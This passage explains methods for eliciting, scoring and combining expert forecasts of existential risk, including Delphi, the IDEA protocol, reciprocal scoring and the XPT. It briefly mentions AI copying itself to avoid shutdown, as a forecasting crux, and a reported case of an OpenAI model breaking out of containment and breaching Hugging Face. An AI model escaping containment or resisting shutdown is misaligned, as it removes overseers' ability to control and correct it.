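0.5² × s²/10 + 0.5² × s² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × s²/10 = 0.325 s²

If nobody had deferred, the variance of the judges' average would have been 0.1 s². The average of the ten judges is now about as accurate as that of three independent judges, because the first speaker's error no longer averages out. Their answers are also closer together, so the panel looks more reliable than it did before.

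### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It lets experts exchange reasons anonymously. Each expert first answers alone in writing and explains why. The organisers then send everyone the reasons and a summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread. After reading these, the experts can keep or change their answers. This repeats until the answers stop changing or the planned rounds are over.

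In an early study published by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers moved much closer together over five questionnaires. Nobody could tell whether the answers had also become more accurate, and organisers of existential risk panels have the same problem.

Anonymity removes the influence of rank, but the panel's median can still anchor experts' estimates. Written rounds are also slow, so an expert who has misread a question may not find out for a month.

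### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a later variant of Delphi that adds direct discussion between the experts. They first research the question and answer it privately. They then see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them, in person or online, while a facilitator asks for evidence on both sides and checks that everyone understands the question in the same way. Each expert then privately gives a second answer, and the organisers combine the second answers with a formula. The experts don't have to agree, so nobody has to give in for the discussion to end.

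For a quantity, such as the number of accidental infections in high-security laboratories next year, each expert answers four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest the number could plausibly be?
2. What is the highest it could plausibly be?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes people consider reasons for low and high values before they settle on a figure. The fourth question addresses overconfidence. According to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, ranges that people describe as 90% certain typically contain the right answer half the time or less. People give ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level the organiser asks for, so it works better to let them choose the range and then say how sure they are of it.

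The organisers can then stretch every range to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert gives a range of 4 to 20, with a best estimate of 10 and 60% confidence in the range. To get a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance on each side of the best estimate by 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. The new range runs from 10 − 6 × 1.5 = 1 to 10 + 10 × 1.5 = 25.

The fourth question doesn't work for the probability of a single event such as extinction. Humanity either will or won't be extinct by 2100, and neither outcome would show whether the "true probability" was between 1% and 5%. For probabilities, users of the protocol normally ask only for the lowest, highest and best estimates. Experts can still answer all four questions about the measurable parts of a risk, such as the number of attacks or infections. Murray and colleagues used the protocol to estimate quantities like these as inputs to their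 models of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

### Whether second answers are better

In a 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi panels with the simple average of answers from people who never interacted. The Delphi panels were more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were also more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Many of these studies had students answer almanac questions, which is very different from having experts judge a new technology.

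Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups to forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, then checked their forecasts against the results. Discussion improved both individual and group answers, although combining people's answers also helped a great deal. Since the study compared people's second answers with their first, some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice. An organiser could measure how much by having a randomly chosen part of the panel reconsider their answers alone.

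Feedback without reasons looks less useful. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues paid 144 students to answer factual questions several times. When the students could see each other's numbers, their answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. This suggests organisers should circulate the reasons along with the numbers. None of these studies tested probabilities below 1% or events decades away, so they are only weak evidence that discussion improves extinction estimates.

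### 272 experts and 24 AI risks

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, took part in three Delphi rounds in September, October and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In later rounds they saw anonymous comments and charts of the panel's answers. The form also filled in their previous answers, which saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the expert reconsidered it.

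The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual was above 10% for 18 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

The study's definition of catastrophe covers far more than existential catastrophes. A million deaths would count, which is about 1/800 of the XPT's threshold for a global catastrophe. So would $100 billion in losses, a power cut across several countries or a total surveillance state. Humanity could recover from most of these. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the highest figures as a 20% risk that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions", but an expert could have given such a figure without expecting any deaths.

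The figures are also averages, and the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. If 80 out of 100 experts say 2% and the other 20 say 60%, the average is 13.6%, even though four in five consider the risk small. The researchers didn't ask for an overall chance of catastrophe, and the 18 figures can't be combined into one because the same event could count under several headings. Treating them as independent 10% risks would give 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but that ignores the possible overlap.

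MIT's Sloan business school describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The study makes the same comparison, citing safety guidelines for dams, among others. But engineers can base estimates of dam failure partly on records of past failures, whereas the study warns that its percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

To qualify, participants needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited people from its own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks, and posted a public form where experts could nominate themselves. It could track replies for the first two routes, where 163 of 826 people completed the survey. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.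 The number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Only 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds. If people with unusual views tire of explaining themselves and drop out, a panel can seem to converge even if nobody has changed their mind. Organisers should therefore compare the first and last answers of the people who completed every round.

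### Why the XPT participants hardly moved

Few of the XPT's participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and payments for persuasive reasoning. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues discuss several explanations that commentators offered for this.

One is that the participants didn't engage enough. Damien Laird, who took part, recalled that comments and messages became less frequent as the tournament went on. Fatigue may have contributed, since the XPT had 172 questions. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also debating a dozen other questions.

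The tournament may also have lacked good advocates. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He was unprepared to explain to sceptics why he thought AI was underhyped in 2022, because he had spent so much time among people who took it seriously.

The payments probably didn't help much either. They rewarded people for persuading others and for predicting what others would forecast, but not for being persuaded. Someone who expected both camps to keep their forecasts could be paid for predicting that.

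Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that experts and superforecasters often made similar short-run forecasts about AI and still disagreed about extinction. The experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both dates were too late, but they were only five years apart, while the two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold.

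### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project than the XPT, with more time and better advocates. If the XPT's problem was too little engagement, this project should have brought the two sides together. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well.

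Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They debated on an online forum and in about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history, and they questioned AI risk specialists, including one from DeepMind.

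The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The group medians were:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
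| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but as a ratio it fell only from 250-fold to 167-fold, or about 7% on a log scale. Much of the movement had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, shortly before the project started.

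The two groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century but disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that people would probably learn to control AI. The concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The groups also gave very different probabilities of AI killing 60% of humanity, so they weren't only disagreeing about whether a few people would survive.

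### Questions that might settle it by 2030

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They then made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each crux, the participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI if the answer turned out to be yes, and the organisers worked out from their other forecasts what they would say if it was no. The median estimates for four of the cruxes were:

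| By 2030... | Concerned: if yes | Concerned: if no | Sceptics: if yes | Sceptics: if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major progress in technologies able to kill everyone | 25% | 25% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

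The evaluators' question was one of the best at reducing disagreement, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Learning whether AI would speed up economic growth before 2030, a common subject of public debate, would have made no difference to the median person in either group.

No single question could have been expected to close most of the gap. As with any conditional forecast, the possible later estimates have to average out to the current one. If q is a sceptic's chance of moving from 0.1% to at least 1%, then

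q × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so q ≤ 10%

By the same calculation, the chance that they will raise their estimate to 20% is at most 1 in 200. A sceptic who expected to be convinced by 2030 would already have a higher estimate.

Each group's estimate depended heavily on whether people its members trusted changed their minds. Deferring to them can be reasonable, because a respected researcher who changes their mind has probably learned something. But it means the 11 people in each group may not have judged independently.

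The sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theory. In July 2026, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach doesn't show that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, but it would be worth asking the 22 participants for new estimates to see whether the sceptics have changed theirs.

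### What agreement would have shown

If both groups had ended at 5%, the sceptics might have learned something important, or they might have given way after weeks of reading material that staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had recommended. The final numbers would be the same either way, so an organiser needs to record what each person says changed their mind and check whether it was evidence.

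*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people can't disagree if they start from identical priors, all know each other's final probabilities, and know that everyone is rational. The theorem seems to imply that honest discussion will naturally lead to agreement, but the paper notes doubts about whether it applies to real disputes, particularly because it assumes identical priors.

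If two groups start from different priors, they can share all their evidence and still disagree. The concerned group's 20% probability is odds of 0.25, and the sceptics' 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. Suppose both groups accept a new piece of evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies both odds by ten, so the concerned group moves to 71% and the sceptics to 1.2%. Their odds still differ by a factor of about 208, as before. To reduce that factor, at least one group has to change its starting odds or interpret the evidence differently.

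The sceptics seemed mostly to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group seemed to start from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this trust may not reflect a general difference in outlook, since anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory.

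Another reader thought the failure to persuade was strong evidence against the concerned group. In his view, if a long argument about the future doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the usual unreliability of such arguments. He added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because their work matters enormously if they are right. His argument has some force, but superforecasters' records come mostly from short-run questions, and they did badly at forecasting AI progress. The sceptics also failed to persuade the concerned group, several of whom had strong forecasting records of their own.

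Lasting disagreement is only informative if the two sides have understood each other. In a survey at the end of the project, each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a third reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out an important one, that survival would require many things to go right. If the sceptics had never seriously considered this argument, some of the remaining disagreement may be due to misunderstanding.

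Researchers rarely come round fully to an opponent's view, even when they can test their dispute directly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported a change in beliefs and 24% reported none. About 41% gave a more complicated answer, often because they had learned when each side's theory holds. The AI project similarly narrowed its dispute to how soon AI will surpass people in every way that matters, whether it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Knowing these points of disagreement is more useful to a government than knowing only that a panel had settled on 5%.

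Some of the participants also agreed more about policy than their estimates suggest. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

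## Scoring judgements when the outcome cannot be observed

After a panel's discussion, the organiser wants to reward accurate judgements, both to learn whom to trust and to give people a reason to work hard. Forecasting tournaments do this with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. This is difficult to apply to extinction because the usual rules barely distinguish between small probabilities, and nobody could collect a reward after the event.

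### The Brier and logarithmic scores at low probabilities

The Brier and logarithmic scores are the best-known proper scoring rules. Both are penalties here, so lower is better. A forecaster who reports r gets a Brier penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. The logarithmic penalty is −ln r if it happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. When the true probability is q, the average Brier penalty is

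q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

Forecasters can't do anything about q(1 − q). They can only reduce (r − q)², which is zero when they report the truth. With the logarithmic score, the avoidable part of the penalty is

q ln(q ÷ r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − r))

which is also zero only when r equals q. If the true chance is 0.1%, the avoidable penalties are:

| Reported probability | Brier | Logarithmic |
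|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 10% | 0.0098 | 0.10 |

If the organiser pays $100 per point and the true risk is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% loses on average less than a cent under the Brier score and 67 cents under the logarithmic score. Neither loss gives forecasters much reason to spend a weekend working out which figure is right. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 0% even does better on average than one who says 1%.

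The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score for rare events because it gives more weight to errors in small probabilities. The expected penalty for reporting 60% for a fair coin toss is about 123 times the penalty for reporting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% under the Brier score, but only about three times under the logarithmic score. Organisers who use the logarithmic score need a rule for forecasts of exactly 0%, because the penalty is infinite if the event happens, and no number of good forecasts can offset it.

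### How many questions it takes

An organiser can also check calibration, meaning whether the events a forecaster calls 1% likely happen about 1% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of n independent events and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of this would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% (the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis) only when n reaches 299. If one event does happen, it takes about 470 questions to reject 1% as too high. With no events, rejecting a forecast of 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions, and rejecting one in a million takes about three million.

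The questions also have to be independent. Asking whether a new pandemic will reach each of 300 cities next year produces 300 answers but little more evidence than asking about one city. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that even with ordinary questions, it takes around 100 to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use a thought experiment to argue that nobody could detect a habit of overstating rare risks. Two forecasters answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability, but one reports them accurately and the other never reports less than 1%. Each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the accurate forecaster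 to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes has a much larger effect on their scores than the tiny difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, and an organiser could ask only the 1,000 or so about these rare events. That would still be a lot of work, but insurers and hospitals keep records of plenty of rare events. Detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions about rare events, which is probably infeasible. Passing either test would also only show skill at judging events such as insurance claims, which may have little to do with judging extinction.

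### Payments and the timing of the event

A scoring rule encourages honesty only if a payment is worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. Let w be the value of a dollar paid if it happens, divided by the value of a dollar paid if it doesn't. Under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, the forecaster then does best by reporting

reported odds = true odds × w

Money would be worthless after extinction, because nobody would be alive to spend it. Forecasters who care only about the payment would therefore do best to report a 0% risk of extinction, whatever they believe. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity could also lead them to underreport the risk, but to a lesser degree. If it halved the value of money, a forecaster who believed the risk was 10% would do best to report about 5%.

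Impatience has the opposite effect. Many questions ask whether an event will happen before a deadline, and organisers often settle them as soon as it does. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of a nuclear attack within 25 years and thinks any attack would come in about ten. They would get their score in ten years if the attack happens and in 25 if it doesn't. If they value money 5% less for each year of waiting, w is 1.05¹⁵, or about 2.1, and their best report is 19%.

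Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, looked for this distortion on Metaculus, which awards reputation points as soon as a question is settled. They compared 775 questions that could only be settled on a scheduled date, such as election results, with 798 about events that could happen early. Their main analysis compared how each of 202 active forecasters answered the two kinds of question, adjusting for differences in topic. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if the event could happen early. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was 79% if the event could happen early.

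Impatience may not be the whole explanation. The forecasts covered 227 days on average, and a discount rate of 5% a year would barely change anyone's answer over that time. People may also overestimate how often things change. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts are too low on questions about whether something will *not* happen, and that a cognitive bias would be unlikely to reverse like this. But expecting too much change would produce both errors. Whatever the cause, the pattern matters for existential risk because most questions there concern disasters that could come at any time.

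Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies. Organisers could increase later payments to make up for the wait, but they would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. They could correct the answers afterwards if they knew the size of the distortion. They could stop rewarding accuracy, but this would also remove a reason to work hard. Hoga and Lehmann prefer the fourth remedy, in which organisers ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and pay everyone on that date. This works well for a question about next year, but few of today's forecasters would still be alive to receive a payment in 2100.

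### Reciprocal scoring

The obvious way round the wait is to pay people for predicting something the organiser can observe now. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed using the forecasts of other skilled people:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Let each team research and discuss the question, then ask every member to predict the other team's median forecast.
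3. Pay each person more the smaller the squared gap between their prediction and that median.

The organiser can pay everyone within days, even if the question is about 2100. Forecasters can't see what the other team is doing, so their best guide to what careful people will conclude is what they conclude themselves after careful work. This gives them a reason to be honest.

Forecasters rewarded for agreeing could also agree on lazy answers. Suppose three forecasters are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable if all three give it, since nobody gains by switching alone. If everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the modelling, only 500 million remains stable.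 This reasoning assumes that serious work leads everyone to the same answer, but in the XPT, superforecasters and AI specialists were still far apart on extinction from AI after months of work.

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways forecasters might still depart from honest, careful answers. They might adjust for a bias they expect in the other team, which is less likely if everyone has a good record. They might ignore information that the other team won't have. Large teams reduce this problem, because if each of 50 members has a 10% chance of finding a given fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, but this reasoning doesn't apply to secrets inside an AI company. They might be lazy, so organisers should require visible contributions to the discussion. They might also collude with a friend on the other team, which organisers can make harder by keeping the teams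 anonymous.

### The original tests

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes based on their Brier scores, the second competed for the same prizes by predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, with zero set at the lottery group's average, so lower numbers are better.

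| Group | People | Best estimate | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters (Brier score) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as rewarding accuracy directly for best estimates, even though it never uses the real outcome. It achieved about two thirds of the improvement that rewarding accuracy did across the whole range of estimates, which included people's high and low values. But all ten questions were about the coming weeks and had public data, so anyone trying to guess the panel's answers could look up the same figures the panel would use.

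In the second test, during the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%.

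Nobody can check most of the policy estimates, but the forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the country had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The 2020 total was still inside the panel's 90% range, and both errors came from a single pandemic, so they may reflect bad luck. Even so, two independent teams of excellent forecasters can agree closely about a disaster while the group badly underestimates it.

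### When everyone shares the bias

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage the people who notice a shared mistake. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, forecasters care about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Their best report is

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π)

If people expect others to reach the same conclusions as they do, their own estimate equals the one they expect from others, and they report it honestly. But suppose everyone else says 5% because they have read the same alarming book, and one forecaster finds an error in it that lowers her own estimate to 1%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she will report 4.6%, and the organiser will hardly notice her discovery. Similarly, a forecaster in a complacent group who found a reason for alarm would report an estimate close to the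 group's.

The XPT used participants' accuracy at predicting one another's forecasts as a possible early sign of whose judgement about the distant future could be trusted. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. More perceptive people may be less worried, but the result could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who puts extinction at 30% and expects many others to be nearly as worried will be far off, while someone near the median who makes the same assumption will do well. Since most of the extreme estimates in the XPT were high, this would make the worried participants look less perceptive even if they were right about the risk.

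Repeating the tournament would also be harder. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the XPT's published medians are now an obvious answer for anyone paid to guess what others will say. Later panels might agree more closely than the first without having learned anything. An organiser could reduce this problem by asking about thresholds and dates for which nobody has published a median.

### Early-warning questions

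Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggested in their 2022 plan that organisers combine reciprocal scoring with questions that resolve within a few years. One proposal was to ask experts for clusters of early-warning signs. Each sign should be closely related to the long-run danger but only loosely related to the others, so that it adds new information. But no data exist on how any sign relates to extinction, so choosing the signs takes the same kind of judgement that the organisers are trying to check.

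The plan also included a formula for ranking questions before anyone knows the answers:

evidence ratio = gap between average forecasts if yes and if no ÷ average spread of forecasts in the two cases

Suppose forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 8% on average if AI passes a certain test, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and at 2% if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The ratio is the 6-point difference divided by the average standard deviation of 2 points, which is 3. (The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) For a question about who will win the World Series, the ratio would be close to zero. Unlike the method that McCaslin and colleagues later used, the ratio doesn't account for how likely the answer is to be yes. It is also higher when forecasters agree within each case, so forecasters who share a mistaken theory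 could give a poor question a high score.

A more promising proposal was to reward explanations for making other people more accurate. If a reader's forecast was p before reading an explanation and p′ afterwards, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

reward = (p − y)² − (p′ − y)²

An explanation that moves a reader from 30% to 50% gains 0.24 points if the event happens and loses 0.16 if it doesn't, so a convincing but misleading argument loses points. The rule works only for questions whose outcomes can be observed, and skill at explaining next year's events may not carry over to explaining extinction risk.

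Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also wanted to ask every long-run question twice, once about the world and once about the other team's answer. They guessed, without data, that forecasts of other people's answers would lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthened. They acknowledged that two teams might agree because they shared a misconception.

### Learning from smaller disasters

For some hazards, researchers can use records of small disasters to help estimate the chance of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often much larger objects hit Earth. Physical models and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

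The method is much less reliable when researchers don't know how quickly the frequency falls. Suppose a certain kind of disaster kills at least a million people once a century, and the frequency of larger ones is proportional to deaths raised to the power −a. Then disasters that kill at least 800 million, about a tenth of humanity, would come

- once in about 2,800 years if a is 0.5
- once in 80,000 years if a is 1.

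A few dozen past disasters can easily be consistent with both values. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) developed ways to check whether forecasts are reliable for extreme outcomes, which the usual methods do poorly, in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. They applied them to rainfall in Europe, where meteorologists have long records. Researchers have far less data on pandemics and wars.

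The largest disasters may also work differently from smaller ones. A pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity might still not reach isolated islands, and governments might become much more careful after a small AI accident. Smaller disasters are therefore reasonable evidence about global catastrophes from natural hazards, weaker evidence about wars and pandemics, and very weak evidence about extinction from AI.

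### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They want governments to explain the forecasts they act on, so they consider how forecasters could provide an explanation.

One way to support a probability estimate is to point to past frequencies. Car insurers do this, and their estimates are good enough for selling insurance even though they might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurers count. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

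A forecaster could also estimate risk from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. The closest attempts for AI assume that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions much less reliable than the physics of asteroids. These attempts also don't address loss of control.

This leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on the report's chart. The written reasons were mostly speculation that anybody might offer, such as that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other subjects wouldn't make a forecaster's estimate of this risk convincing, just as an excellent election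 forecaster couldn't convince them that aliens will land within a year. Averaging many forecasts wouldn't help either if the forecasters share a bias.

They suspect that any such bias is upward, partly because AI experts are self-selected and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that the logarithmic score also raises estimates, because the penalty for a mistaken 0% is infinite and uncertain forecasters therefore do best by choosing the high end of their range.

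The argument about the score is weak. When the true risk is 0.1%, saying 1% worsens the expected score almost five times as much as saying 0.01%. Someone who thinks 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 are equally likely to be the true risk gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 0.37%, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote. The mean is near the top of that range, but reporting it is not a bias, because it is the correct probability for a person with those beliefs.

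Narayanan and Kapoor end their argument with how governments use risk estimates. A 1% chance of billions of deaths has such a large expected harm that it seems to justify halting AI development, even if the 1% is only a guess. They would prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. In the preface to the 2026 reissue, they say that the estimates have become no more rigorous since 2024, and that officials should realise that no validated method produced them.

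### Replies, and what a government can still use

Ezra Karger replies, in Rodriguez and Harris's interview, that people who debate policy already rely on forecasts without stating them. For example, lawmakers who hold a hearing on AI risk are assuming that the risk is big enough to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented that this is hard to say confidently if the forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people can sometimes judge whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing its size, but they would still need evidence that restrictions would raise it.

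Karger also thinks stated numbers make disagreements easier to discuss. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and anyone who disagrees with the median can say by how much and why. He accepts that both the experts and the superforecasters in the XPT might be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor can agree with much of this, since they don't object to such forecasts as research.

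Policymakers can also use a range of estimates instead of a single number. A policy is worth its cost if

risk > cost ÷ (share of the risk it removes × loss if the catastrophe happens)

Suppose a government values each life at $1 million, so that losing 800 million people counts as a loss of $800 trillion. With costs and effects invented for illustration, the thresholds are:

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the risk exceeds |
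|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | $8 billion | 10% | 0.01% |
| A halt to advanced AI | $40 trillion | 50% | 10% |

In the XPT, superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 2.13%, and experts put it at 12%. Both estimates are far above the threshold for safety testing, so the government could go ahead with testing without deciding which group to believe, even if both had overestimated the risk a hundredfold. The threshold for a halt falls between the two estimates, so that decision depends on which group is right.

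Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore holds for expensive policies whose value depends on the exact number. It is much weaker for cheap policies, although someone still has to estimate how much of the risk a policy would remove, and that estimate is as hard to check as the risk itself. Before supporting a halt based on the experts' 12%, a government would need good reasons to prefer that figure to the superforecasters' 2.13%. Reciprocal scoring can't provide those reasons, because it rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts and never checks the forecasts against what happens.

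## Combining the answers and reporting their spread

Suppose that, after discussion, five judges put the chance that an engineered pathogen will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. An organiser who wants a single number could report the mean (5.2%), the median (1%) or the geometric mean of odds (0.66%). The mean is about eight times the geometric mean of odds. The XPT's AI experts and superforecasters differed by about the same factor on extinction from AI, so the choice of combining rule can affect the result as much as the choice of panel.

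### Means, medians and odds

To find the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and multiplies the n sets of odds together. The nth root of the product is the combined odds:

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The organiser then converts this back into a probability. Changing one answer at a time shows what each rule responds to:

| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
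|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 1% | 0.66% |
| Lowest falls from 0.01% to one in a billion | 5.2% | 1% | 0.07% |
| Middle rises from 1% to 4% | 5.8% | 4% | 0.88% |
| Highest rises from 20% to 90% | 19.2% | 1% | 1.3% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. In the original set, one judge's answer of 20% accounts for 77% of the mean. The geometric mean is much more sensitive than the mean to very low answers, and the median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

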